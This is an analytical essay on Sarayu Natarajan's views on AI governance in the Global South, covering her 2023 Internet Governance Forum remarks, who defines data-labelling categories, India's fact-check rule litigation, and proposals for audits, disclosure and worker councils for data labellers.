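# Sarayu Natarajan on AI governance and responsible AI in the Global South

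## Who Sarayu Natarajan is, and the dispute over who sets the rules for AI

Sarayu Natarajan is an Indian political scientist who founded Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru that studies technology and society. Part of her work concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that limit what companies and governments do with artificial intelligence. She approaches it from the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania), which some writers call the "majority world" or "global majority".

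According to OpenUK's *Sarayu Natarajan*, a speaker biography, Natarajan holds a degree in arts and law from the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, a master's in public policy from Columbia University and a doctorate in political science from King's College London. She also spent some years in business. INK Fellows' *Sarayu Natarajan* lists her employers as the consultancy McKinsey, the venture investor Elevar Equity and Gray Matters Capital, where she managed programmes. The date of Aapti's founding is less certain, but The Org's *Sarayu Natarajan*, an entry in an online business directory, gives October 2018 as her start date as founder.

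OpenUK lists her research themes as digital infrastructure, citizenship, and the inclusion and governance of technologies. For example, Omidyar Network India, an impact investor, backed an Aapti project on what stops low-income communities from using the digital systems that Indian cities run. Aapti works through two labs, the Data Economy Lab and the Digital Public Lab, according to Datasphere Observatory's *Aapti Institute* (2025), and it aims its findings at people who make policy or build technology.

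Partners' publications show some of the funding sources for this work. Omidyar Network India includes Aapti in its portfolio. The US aid agency USAID supported a nine-month study of data in Indian schools by Mozilla and Aapti, which Mozilla Foundation's *Astha Kapoor* dates to June 2024. GIZ, Germany's development agency, published an Aapti report on AI labour in 2026 on behalf of the German development ministry. This list is certainly incomplete, and it doesn't show what share of the funding came from each source.

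### Who writes the agenda

Natarajan joined an existing debate about who makes the rules for AI. Critics say that people in a few rich countries set the agendas for AI ethics and AI safety, while other countries supply data and labour and then receive the finished systems.

Two counts suggest that Europe and North America write most of the agendas for AI. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good. Europe and North America produced 58 per cent of them. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) gives the same share from a separate inventory, and 1.4 per cent for Africa. Both counts are old, and neither measures whether anyone followed the documents.

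Anthony and colleagues argue that it matters where a guideline comes from because technical work involves value judgements. For example, developers of a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis have to choose between keeping false alarms low and keeping missed cases low, and the choice depends on which mistake they think is worse. People bring the norms of their own society to such choices, and to deciding what counts as a risk. In the North, Anthony and colleagues write, AI safety tends to be about systemic failures of the technology. Many people in the South have more reason to worry about extraction, exclusion and a supply chain that sends the value abroad.

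Much of that supply chain is data labelling, or annotation, in which people attach categories to images, text or speech so that an AI system can learn from them. City St George's' *Dr Alex Taylor calls for an ethical approach to data labelling* (2021) describes a webinar that year, linked to Aapti's research on Indian labelling startups, where panellists traced many AI products back to outsourced workers, largely in the Global South. Aapti returned to the point in GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026). Technology firms send the work to places with lower wages and weaker protections, and they keep the intellectual property that comes out of it. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published before India's AI summit of February 2026, the journalist Karen Hao argues that calling Southern countries "data rich", though it sounds like praise, reinforces colonial dynamics.

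The finished product sometimes does not fit the country where it is used. Tanzania's government wanted AI tools to help it decide which roads to repair first. More than 95 per cent of the country's roadways are partially paved dirt roads, and the existing algorithms, trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, fell short. The government and a group of scientists had to label a set of Tanzanian images by hand and train a new algorithm from scratch. Their work is encouraging in its way, though it required a government with the will and the partners to do it. An ordinary user with a grievance has fewer options. Anthony and colleagues note that multinationals tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, so a complaint in another country goes to a regional office that handles sales or operations.

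Power over AI does not divide as neatly as the words "North" and "South" suggest. Anthony and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm in the United States whose racial bias cut the number of Black patients it identified for extra care by more than half. Those patients lived in the richest AI-producing country in the world but had no more say over the system than a Tanzanian driver. Png makes a similar caveat and adds that the West is not the only power, because China's companies and standards bodies now also shape AI across the South.

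### More seats or more power

Critics who agree on the complaint can still want quite different remedies, and Png, writing from the Oxford Internet Institute, separates two of them.

One is to invite more people. Bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum have tried to include Southern voices in their work on AI principles, in the name of "inclusive" governance. Png doesn't object to the invitations, but sees a problem that development scholars call the paradox of participation. A forum can have perfectly proportional attendance while the harms continue, because the hosts still control the money, choose the topics and make the decisions. Png also notes that global AI initiatives often ask civil society groups to join consultations as volunteers, which favours those who can spare the time.

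The other remedy is to shift control of the money, the agenda and the decisions to the Global South. Png treats inclusion as a first step towards that. Southern governments and civil society groups would challenge rules that shut them out and be recognised as experts on the harms they experience. They would also propose alternatives, including coalitions of Southern states and "co-governance", in which affected communities share decisions with officials.

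Aapti's own finances show the limits of this second remedy. The Bengaluru institute has a valuable voice in the debate, but it studies Southern workers with German or American money, so funders in Bonn or Washington still help decide which studies happen.

Seats also raise the problem of who should fill them. When Kenya's government built a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took it to court, arguing that the system violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. If an international body reserved a seat for Kenya, the government and the groups that sued it would say very different things there. Png uses the case to argue that tensions between Southern states and their citizens need attention too, which seems to me a stronger point than the main contrast between North and South.

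The case for moving power is stronger on what is wrong than on whether moving power would fix it. Png's paper brings together other scholars' research, and its examples of successful co-governance come from fields such as participatory budgeting, school reform and policing in Brazil, Mexico, the United States and India. A city can open its budget to residents because it controls the budget. No Southern government has such control over a model that a company trains in California, although it can set conditions on the model's use at home.

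Context-specific governance means rules and remedies that fit the place, language and institutions in which people build or use an AI system. Participatory governance means giving the people affected by a system a say in its rules and a way to hold its makers to account. A ministry could write rules that suit local conditions without consulting anyone affected, so context-specific governance is not always participatory.

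The argument against both is that some risks cross borders and need common rules. A model trained in one country can do damage in another, and a small state can do little about it alone. If every country writes its own rules, companies can also move work to wherever the rules are weakest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. The GIZ report, a study of Southern workers from the critics' side of the dispute, recommends binding international standards to prevent this. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, raises worries that include mass job loss, disinformation and AI that escapes human control, and concludes that Southern countries should be part of that discussion.

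Accepting common rules doesn't settle who writes them or how much they should specify in advance. That depends largely on whether a harm looks the same everywhere. Loss of control over a powerful system probably would. Privacy is a harder case. Png cites South Africa's Smart ID card, which reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them, an association that a drafter in Geneva could easily miss. Png mentions a compromise from the literature, standards that are comparable across countries without being identical. This would suit labour rules fairly well, since a shared minimum could stop companies from seeking out the country with the weakest law, and local inspectors would still have to enforce it.

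### What Natarajan has said, and where

Natarajan made her longest known statement on these questions at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, firms, researchers and civil society discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. In Png's terms, the IGF can offer seats in the discussion but has little power to hand over. After the 2022 forum, the IGF gained a working group, the Policy Network on AI (PNAI), which studied AI governance from a Global South perspective.

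Natarajan spoke at length on a panel at the 2023 forum in Kyoto. The other evidence for her views on AI is limited to a workshop proposal, some comments to the press and a summary of a talk she gave in Bengaluru. In an article from about early 2023 on the news site Context, she explains why labelling work can suit women who want to earn from home, and why many lack the devices or the credit to start. Swissnex's summary of the talk, *Why AI Demands More from Philanthropy Than Funding Alone* (2025), mostly paraphrases her. Its subjects include public-interest AI, which is AI built mainly to serve social needs, including needs that bring little profit.

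Natarajan has also co-written one substantial text, *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (Natarajan, Barua and colleagues, 2025), a chapter for the United Nations Development Programme. It examines how generative AI is affecting online freelancers and discusses algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, rate or end people's work. The evidence is modest. The five authors compared job postings before and after generative AI tools became public and found a weak effect that was not statistically significant, then interviewed a small group of workers and 12 experts. The chapter recommends, among other things, that labour law include online gig workers and that platforms disclose their fees more clearly. Natarajan is the first author, so it is fair to assume she endorses the chapter, but nobody outside the team can tell which sentences she wrote.

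A limited search found no newspaper column on AI under her name, and the podcasts it found are of limited help. IIIT Bangalore's *Technology, Together* released a 39-minute interview with her in 2022, and its published description covers the founding of Aapti and its goals without mentioning AI. She also co-hosted IVM Podcasts' *Ganatantra*, a show about Indian politics, with the lawyer Alok Prasanna Kumar.

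Aapti's institutional reports are far more plentiful, but they may not reflect Natarajan's own views, because her colleagues have their own lines of work. Astha Kapoor, Aapti's co-founder, leads the Data Economy Lab. Vinay Narayan co-leads the AI research practice, according to the Open Data Institute's *Vinay Narayan*. A paper by two more colleagues, Sridaran and Girish, recommends data stewardship as part of the answer to AI regulation. Data stewardship opens data to responsible use while the communities that produced it keep their agency.

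The GIZ report's title page gives Aapti Institute as the author, but that is weak evidence of Natarajan's own views. The acknowledgements credit Sreya Nair with the research and thank Natarajan and three colleagues for contributions and guidance. Two people outside Aapti's team provided technical guidance for GIZ. Natarajan may well agree with the report's call for binding international standards, but her name in the acknowledgements is not evidence that she does.

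## Kyoto, 2023: local context, legal protection and who defines AI's categories

The PNAI held its main session at the Kyoto forum on the morning of 11 October 2023. It had just published its first report, which covered gender and race, the environment, and how to make different countries' AI rules work together. Natarajan spoke for about ten of the session's ninety minutes. The other panellists included Owen Larter, director of public policy at Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, and Nobuhisa Nishigata of the Japanese government.

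Captions exist for other Kyoto sessions, but a search found none for this one, leaving two written accounts. Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was generated by software from the recording and carries a disclaimer that its accuracy cannot be guaranteed. The IGF's official account, *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reuses much of the same text and credits the same tool, so agreement between the two confirms very little. The software gave the PNAI two wrong names and turned the name of an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, presumably the Yanomami, into "Anamames". Both accounts are good enough for the gist of Natarajan's arguments, but none of their wording can be reliably attributed to her.

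### False information and the law

Natarajan argued that generative AI has made false content cheaper to produce, when the internet had already made it cheap to spread. She meant both misinformation, which people pass on in good faith, and disinformation, which they spread on purpose. She said countries should respond through the rule of law, with concrete legal protections, and that lawmakers should first understand the setting in which people make and share the false material. She doesn't name a particular protection in either account, or say who should decide that a claim is false.

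India had already faced the second problem. On 6 April 2023, six months before the Kyoto session, its electronics ministry amended the country's rules for online platforms. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host posts about the "business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) expected the government to appoint everyone in the unit.

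Under the rule, a platform that ignored the fact-check unit risked losing its "safe harbour". This protection, in Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, exempts platforms from liability for what users post as long as they meet certain conditions. Deleting one post costs a platform almost nothing and a lawsuit can be very expensive, so a sensible compliance officer would delete the post even if it was probably lawful.

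The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. In January 2024 the two judges hearing the case disagreed. Justice G.S. Patel thought the rule made the government the final arbiter of truth about its own affairs, and wrote that "misleading" was "entirely subjective". Justice Neela Gokhale found the challenge premature because it rested on fears of misuse. That was a fair objection, since the unit had not begun work. In March the Supreme Court stopped the government from setting up the unit until a third judge had ruled.

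That judge, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel on 20 September 2024. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* reports that he faulted the rule for making the government the final judge of "fake news" about itself. Rediff's *'Unconstitutional'* (2024) adds that he found the wording vague and broad enough to deter individuals and platforms from lawful speech. The court also held that the rule went beyond Article 19(2) of the constitution, which lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech and does not include falsehood alone.

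The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the Bombay ruling but agreed to hear the case before three judges, and said it would set principles for curbing misinformation online. The Wire reports that when the petitioners asked who decides what is fake, the government replied, "when we see it, we know it is fake". The Association of Indian Magazines welcomed the court's refusal because, as Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026) explains, the unit cannot operate during the appeal. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal yet.

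Officials can also get posts removed through Section 79(3)(b) of the same act, under which a platform can lose safe harbour if it leaves material up after the government has notified it that the material is unlawful. Singh (2026) reported in August, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that officials were using this clause to force Meta and X to take down posts, with little transparency or legal recourse. Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani have challenged Sahyog, the government's portal for such notices. The Bombay High Court put their petitions off indefinitely on 11 September 2026, Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*. The Supreme Court had halted proceedings on the issue there and in Karnataka, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

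A user who wants a post restored may have to go as far as the country's highest court. *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages* (Bakshi, 2026) describes how a branch of the Aam Aadmi Party, which opposes the national government, got its pages back on condition that the objectionable posts came down. Few ordinary users could take a dispute with Meta to that court.

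These cases weaken the simple version of Natarajan's argument. An Indian ministry wrote the fact-check rule as a concrete legal measure for Indian conditions, and the court still found it unconstitutional. Fitting a law to its context does not protect people from the government that writes it. However, the rule of law worked here, since a comedian and two press associations beat that government in court.

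But the Bombay court took more than a year to dispose of a single rule, and nobody can bring ten thousand machine-made posts before a judge. For a law to keep up with such posts, a platform or an official has to make the first decision. The law can still constrain that decision. For example, it could define falsehood narrowly and tie it to a specific harm, keep the decision away from anyone the post criticises, and give the user notice and a quick appeal. Natarajan's appeal to the rule of law leaves room for such safeguards, but she doesn't propose them in either account of the session.

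### Who writes the list of labels

Natarajan's second argument was that workers in the Global South do much of the data labelling for AI, but the Western companies that order the work usually define the categories. Digital Watch lists car, bus, language, gender and race as examples. She concluded that bias comes from how companies make AI as well as from the prejudices of the society around it.

The two kinds of bias need different remedies. If labellers bring their own prejudices to the work, a company can train them, or have several people label each image and compare the answers, but neither method helps if the list is wrong.

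In a hypothetical example, a client sends 1,000 street images to a labelling firm in India. Each image shows one vehicle, and 150 of them show auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in Indian cities. The client allows only the labels "car", "bus" and "truck", so the labellers have agreed to call an auto-rickshaw a car, the nearest match. They never make a careless mistake.

| | Car | Bus | Truck | Auto-rickshaw | Images with a true label |
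|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the images show | 600 | 160 | 90 | 150 | – |
| Client's list, nearest match | 750 | 160 | 90 | no such label | 850 |
| Client's list, skipping allowed | 600 | 160 | 90 | no such label | 850 |
| Amended list | 600 | 160 | 90 | 150 | 1,000 |

With the client's list, no more than 850 of the 1,000 images can get a correct label. Adding a second or third labeller would not raise that number, because they would also label the auto-rickshaws "car". Better pay might help the workers in other ways, but it would not raise the number either. If the client let labellers skip images that don't fit the list, there would be no false labels, but the model would never learn from the images of auto-rickshaws.

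The client's own checks would probably miss the problem. If the client tested the finished model on labelled images it had held back, those images would carry the same labels, so a model that calls every auto-rickshaw a car would get a perfect score. A city that used this model to count traffic on those streets would record 750 cars instead of 600, and no auto-rickshaws. It might then plan too much car parking and no auto-rickshaw stands. Nobody could correct the count later from the labels alone, because they don't distinguish the 150 auto-rickshaws from the 600 cars.

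If the labellers can amend the list, they add "auto-rickshaw" and every image can have a true label. But then someone has to decide whether a three-wheeled goods carrier belongs in the new category, the firm may have to go back over earlier batches, and the client has to train a model with four possible answers. An easier compromise is an "other" label with space for a note, which at least keeps the 150 images separate until somebody looks at them. All of these changes need the client's consent, which is why Natarajan's question about who defines the categories matters.

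A client could reasonably want a short list of categories for a model that will be used only where its makers intended. A company that builds parking sensors for German cities doesn't need a category for auto-rickshaws, and every extra category slows labelling and makes disagreements more common. A Western list isn't necessarily bad, and an Indian company in a hurry could leave out the same vehicle. But the case for a short list fails when someone sells the model to a city in another country, as Tanzania's trouble with road-repair algorithms showed.

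Categories for people are much harder to choose than categories for vehicles. Everyone can agree on what an auto-rickshaw is, and including it in the list harms nobody. An American list of social groups would probably omit caste, which could hide discrimination against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order. But a model that learned to infer caste from surnames or photographs could also be used to discriminate against them. Giving Indian labellers control of the list would not solve this problem, because they belong to castes too, and the people with most to lose may have no part in the decision. Natarajan argues convincingly about where some errors come from, but it doesn't follow that labellers should have final authority over the categories.

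An audience member at the session made a related argument that assessments of AI systems should cover their effects on workers and how they categorise people, as well as their technical performance. Larter told the same session that evaluation of AI systems lacked clarity and needed more investment. More investment would do little for the imaginary city above unless someone also asked local people what the test had left out.

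### Small language models and mixed forums

Natarajan applied the same reasoning to language, arguing that biases also arise there from the labelling categories or from the text that goes into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She welcomed efforts to build such models for languages outside the mainstream, often by small organisations that work within a particular community. These models would let more people use generative AI in the languages they speak.

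Building its own model appeals to a small group partly because the group can choose the text and categories itself, without asking a distant client to amend a list. But the accounts of the session name no organisation and give no test results, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since October 2023, so the failures of that year's models are weak evidence for building separate ones now. A fair comparison would test a current general model against the community's model, one language and one task at a time. An average over "Indian languages" would hide too much, because Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a lot of text online, while Santali has far fewer speakers and much less text.

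The test questions would also need care. Testers who translate an English exam into Santali find out whether a model can handle the grammar, but not whether it knows the local names for crops, kin or land. One would expect this kind of gap from Natarajan's argument about categories. A small organisation may be valuable for writing tests that cover this local knowledge, even if a large company ends up with the better model.

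Larter took a position at the session that is relevant to these groups, although neither account connects the two. He supported open-source AI as a way to spread the benefits, but because of the risk of misuse, he favoured a middle path in which companies give people access to advanced models without releasing sensitive weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A small organisation that wants to adapt a strong model to a neglected language often needs those weights, or else has to work through the owner's service on the owner's terms. Security may justify the restriction for the most capable models, but the restriction again leaves the community group dependent on the company.

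Natarajan also argued that people who build AI and people who make policy start from different kinds of evidence, and she wanted forums where they could talk without judging each other. This point appears only in Digital Watch's account, not in the official one. In support, an audience member said that governments increasingly carry out regulations through technical standards, so people who can't follow the technical discussion lose their influence over the policy.

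Such a conversation might help with labelling. An engineer may treat a category list as a specification to keep short and consistent, while a sociologist may see it as a decision about who gets recognised. If neither accuses the other of ignorance or bad faith, the engineer might learn about the auto-rickshaws, and the sociologist might learn about the difficulties of adding a fourth category. The PNAI was an attempt at this kind of exchange, and an IGF presentation describes it as open to everyone. The PNAI also aimed to learn from governance frameworks written in and for the "Majority World" and in "non-latinate languages".

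But not every dispute comes from a misunderstanding. A client that keeps its list short to save money may fully understand the consequences, and a forum that discourages judgement could let it avoid being questioned about them. Png's paradox of participation, in which everyone attends but the hosts still decide, also applies here. A non-judgemental forum is a good place to discover a problem, but the people harmed by that problem will usually need a contract, a regulator or a court to get it fixed.

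### One framework or many

Larter wanted a globally coherent framework for AI governance. The G7, a group of rich democracies, was then negotiating a code of conduct, which he saw as an important part of that framework. He offered as models the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has helped governments agree on what the risks are.

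A multinational company has an obvious interest in one set of rules, since complying with one is cheaper than complying with fifty. That interest doesn't make Larter wrong, and a Southern critic of the industry also gave a reason for common rules. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, the founder of a Brazilian policy group, warned the session that competition between countries could produce a race to the bottom. He suggested that Southern countries press their interests through BRICS and the G20, which both include large Southern economies. He and Larter both saw a need for coordination, but they looked to different forums for it.

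Aviation is a better model for Natarajan's side than it may seem, because each state applies ICAO's international standards through its own law and must notify the organisation if it departs from one. Nishigata proposed something similar for AI, a treaty loose enough for each government to adapt to its own needs. The comparison is limited because people everywhere agree on what counts as a plane crash, but the ministry in Delhi may see a lie in a post that people in Mumbai read as satire.

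The two positions can be combined if the common rules cover procedure and leave most of the content to each country. For labelling, an international standard could require companies to publish their category lists, accept proposals from labellers and local users, and give reasons when they refuse one. It would not specify whether "auto-rickshaw" belongs on the list. For false information, the standard could require an independent decision-maker, clear definitions, notice and appeal, while national law would define which falsehoods are unlawful. India's fact-check rule would have failed the first two requirements. Chief Justice Surya Kant similarly said at the March 2026 hearing that any regulation of online misinformation would need clearly defined safeguards.

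Even under this arrangement, a government that wants to silence critics has little reason to accept an independent decision-maker, and no international body could force one on it. The government would then use local tailoring as an excuse to leave out the safeguards. A company can also publish its lists and reject every proposal it receives, so the procedure helps only if somebody can penalize it for rejecting proposals without good reason.

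Who drafts the procedure also matters. Nishigata acknowledged that the G7's discussions lacked a Global South perspective and suggested that the PNAI report could supply one. The report wouldn't give anyone outside the G7 a vote, however. The session's recommendations were milder than Natarajan's arguments. An early version called for fairness, accountability and transparency across the AI "value chain", the sequence of work from data to finished product. Only accountability remained in the longer list of takeaways, and neither version mentioned who chooses the labels.

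## From 2023 to 2026: giving workers a say over AI

Natarajan had also proposed an hour-long conversation about workers for the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, with Aapti colleagues and Shakhlo Kakharova of GIZ. Their proposal, *Working the algorithm* (2023), brings together two groups that policy often treats separately. Software manages drivers, couriers and other platform workers, while data labellers do the work that trains the software. In the proposal's words, "the algorithm makes work and work makes the algorithm". It argues that both groups have no say in decisions and no way to hold anyone to account.

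The session probably never took place. The forum's page for it lists no time or room, though the page for another Aapti event that week lists both, and no report of the session has turned up. Five people signed the text, so it is hard to tell which words are Natarajan's.

The two groups have since begun to merge. In September 2025, Uber started a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets its drivers label data through the company's systems, according to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*. Drivers in the pilot whose work is managed by an algorithm may now also help train a different one.

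### Two research projects

The other Aapti event, on 9 October 2023, launched a toolkit for businesses made with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The Internet Governance Forum's *Practical Toolkits for AI Risk Mitigation for Businesses* (2023) doesn't list Natarajan among the speakers, and Digital Watch's automatic transcript of the same title (2023) labels the main speaker as her colleague Soujanya Sridharan. But this speaker says "I'm Sarayu", and Nusrat Khan of UNDP thanks her by that name. The transcript almost certainly records Natarajan's own words, and does so much better than the summaries of the PNAI session.

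The toolkit came with UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Potential Impacts on Human Rights in India* (2022), which UNDP credits to Aapti without naming individual authors. Natarajan told the audience that the team reviewed literature and law, interviewed experts, and spoke to a small number of gig workers. It studied effects on consumers in health and finance, and on workers in retail and gig work. She concluded that "there is no sector that is risk free". For example, UNDP (2022) reported in its announcement that AI credit scoring had rated women below men with similar finances. It also found that gig workers had inadequate incomes, didn't know how the software rated them, and had little chance of redress.

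Natarajan's main idea at the launch was that AI has three layers: the technology, the company's policies and the law around both. On a delivery platform, an algorithm allocates the orders, but managers set the incentives, the required hours and the grounds for deactivating an account. An auditor who looked only at the code could therefore miss the rule that led to a courier losing their job.

The toolkit is a list of questions for a company to ask about its risks, its duties and its remedies for people it harms. Natarajan suggested that companies might care because of consumer trust, adoption of their products and fear of bad headlines. Those incentives are plausible for a lender whose customers can leave, but much weaker for a labelling contractor, since the people who use the finished AI system rarely know that the contractor exists. Neither UNDP's announcement nor the transcript names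 a company that had used the toolkit.

Aapti's three 2026 studies for GIZ are closer to the subject of the workshop. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*, researched by Sreya Nair, covers working conditions. *Engineered Precarities*, researched by Ritvik Gupta, examines algorithmic management, and *Fragmented Responsibility*, researched by Nighat, deals with outsourcing. The team reviewed published work, interviewed 38 experts for 45 to 60 minutes each, and held online consultations on Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia.

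This method is good at finding problems but can't show how common they are. Former content moderators took part, but the team didn't survey a sample of workers. Of the 21 experts who agreed to be named, only one works for an organisation based in India. The studies describe contracts shorter than six months, pay of about $2 an hour or less in some places, constant monitoring, and confidentiality agreements that stop workers from discussing their conditions. Participants from South Asia worried most about legal recognition, because many platforms there class data workers as independent contractors, which excludes them from the minimum wage and social security.

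### Audits and disclosure

The workshop proposal included a planned discussion of independent audits but didn't specify who should carry them out. In a study for GIZ, Nighat recommends that governments in the countries that buy the work require independent third-party audits. Participants in the consultations broadly agreed that such duties should fall on the companies that order the work rather than on individual contractors. Because remote work has no factory to visit, auditors would need task logs, pay rates and records of rejected work. The audits would give workers evidence that a court or labour inspector could use.

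An audit can also hide the problem it was meant to find. Nighat's example is B Corp certification, a label for socially responsible companies. A company needed 80 points out of 200 to pass, so it could make up for poor treatment of workers with a good environmental score. The organisation behind the label has announced minimum standards for each area from 2026, which should help.

Workers can sometimes act without waiting for an auditor. Oyange (2026), of the African Content Moderators Union, describes an audit of outsourcing companies in Kenya and Nigeria that relied on the European Union's data protection law. Requests under that law produced employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the companies had never given to the moderators bound by them. This approach depends on European law applying to the employer, and it may not apply to an Indian firm that labels images for an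 Indian client.

Disclosure would require the company to tell workers in advance how its system measures and pays them. One of Gupta's interviewees described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and employers often demand 98 or 99 per cent accuracy, according to Nair's study. At that pace, a worker would complete 576 tasks in a hypothetical eight-hour shift and could make 11 mistakes under a 98 per cent threshold, or five under a 99 per cent threshold. A worker who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether they will lose their bonus after a seventh mistake, and the same study describes bonuses that make up 50 to 70 per cent of total pay.

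Workers also need to know what counts as a mistake. If the client's list of categories has no correct label for an image, the software may mark down a labeller who refuses to pick a wrong one. The rule that manages the worker then also damages the data, which connects the two halves of the workshop's argument.

Companies will object that their systems are trade secrets, or that disclosure helps cheats. The second objection is partly right. One Indian freelancer told Context that he sometimes rented out his ID on a labelling platform, and a full description of the platform's identity checks would make that easier. But companies can tell workers their pay formula and error limit without revealing those checks. Gupta's study for GIZ suggests opening more sensitive material to labour organisations that have the workers' consent, and possibly to state inspectors.

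China requires companies to file details of certain algorithms with the state, but Gupta notes that this may inform only regulators, not workers. Norway's Transparency Act gives companies three weeks to answer requests for information, but it doesn't require details such as pay per task.

### Explanations and councils

An explanation gives the platform's reason for a single decision, such as suspending an account or rejecting a batch of labels. Workers could use it to spot an error and appeal. Khan made the same point in Kyoto about gig workers with a grievance and people whose loan applications had failed.

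Many workers may not know there is anything to ask about. In The Tribune's *CeRAI calls for human centric AI in gig work*, Krishnan Narayanan, a researcher on an Indian study of gig work, says workers may claim they have never used AI even though it affects them every day. To them it is simply "the platform". An explanation written for engineers or a message that their work was "low quality" would be useless to them. Under Natarajan's three layers, a good explanation would also include the company policy that turned a low score into a suspension.

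A worker who gets a clear explanation may still be suspended. Gupta's study therefore recommends that companies employ people who can review a decision and overturn it. This costs money, and companies may be tempted to hire a reviewer with too many cases and no real authority.

Worker advisory councils are the most ambitious of the four remedies because they would let workers influence the rules before anyone breaks them. The proposal mentions that Aapti had set up mechanisms for such councils but doesn't describe their members, powers or results. Nair's study more specifically proposes writing elected worker councils or union representation into the contracts between outsourcing firms and their clients. Binding the client makes sense because it often sets the deadlines and categories that a local manager can't change.

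A council that can only advise may be worse than none if the company uses it to show that it has consulted workers. Gupta points to Austria, Germany, Italy and Sweden, where worker representatives have a role in introducing monitoring technology. Bargaining has also worked for the Alphabet Workers Union, which won a contract that bans invasive digital monitoring of some Google contract staff and guarantees them at least six weeks' severance. An advisory council should be judged by whether it could win similar protections.

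It is unclear who would sit on such a council in India. Gupta found unions for IT staff and for drivers and couriers, but none centred on data work. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* gives several reasons why data workers struggle to organise, including murky outsourcing arrangements and the uncertain future of the work. Fear is another reason. In Kenya, 43 moderators sued Meta, alleging that they had lost their jobs and been blacklisted for trying to form a union.

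All four remedies are weaker because the client can leave. Nighat's study reports that after moderators organised in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana, leaving more than 180 people without recourse. Such a move is quick because software lets a company hire and manage people in a country where it has no office. If a state imposes strict rules on its own, the workers it means to protect may lose their jobs.

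The GIZ studies propose shared minimum standards among neighbouring countries, and legal liability for the company at the top of the chain. Liability looks more promising, since a company couldn't escape it by moving the work elsewhere. Kenya's courts have allowed moderators to sue Meta there, but that protection is fragile. Nair's study describes a 2024 bill that would shield technology companies from liability for their contractors' abuses. Nighat's study describes the same measure as already law, though the source it cites calls it a bill.

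### What Indian law now requires

India had no dedicated, binding AI law as of April 2026, according to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). The government's November 2025 AI guidelines are voluntary. A proposed bill on AI ethics and accountability provides for bias audits and a way to bring complaints.

Platform workers get more from labour law. The central Code on Social Security, passed in 2020 and in force since November 2025, recognises gig and platform workers but is mainly about benefits. Rajasthan, Karnataka and Bihar have gone further with their own laws. According to Gupta, Bihar's 2025 act lets workers ask what personal data a platform collects and how it uses automated monitoring and decisions, and lets them seek a review of a decision. It also covers explanations and advance notice when a platform ends their work. Platforms in Bihar and Karnataka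 must share information about registered workers with the state, which tracks payments into a welfare fund.

Bihar has adopted much of what the workshop proposed on disclosure and explanations. Gupta does not mention any requirement in these laws to commission independent audits or set up worker councils. India's data protection law, with rules issued in 2025, also lets people see and correct their data, but Gupta considers it too new to judge.

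This may not help data labellers much. Gupta found no measure anywhere written specifically for data work, and the Indian state laws grew out of disputes over rides and deliveries. Someone employed by a labelling firm in a small town isn't a gig worker. A freelancer on an American platform may be one, but officials in Patna would struggle to make that platform explain a suspension.

### Women, and who gains the jobs

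For many Indian women, the more immediate problem is getting digital labelling work at all. Natarajan told Context in 2023 that people regard such jobs as respectable and "clean and safe", partly because women can do them from home. She added that women have less access to phones and laptops and find it harder to get credit to buy them. The article cites a 2021 study by the research group IT for Change, which found that women made up less than a quarter of Indian workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

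A local office can solve the equipment problem. Context interviewed a woman in the small Kerala town of Mannarkkad who had a master's degree and earned about $220 a month at a labelling firm near her home, with regular hours and no night shifts. She was pleased with the job. A law that drove her employer away would hurt her, and any council should include both people who want to keep this work and people who want to change it.

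Some labelling jobs are much less "clean and safe" than others. Content moderators may spend the day looking at sexual violence, and Nair's study cites research that such material harms women more than men. Working from home also lets employers watch workers in their houses by webcam. UNDP later commissioned Aapti to study the risks of generative AI for women and gender minorities, and published the study as *Understanding Generative AI's Implications on Gender Using a Value Chain Approach* (2024).

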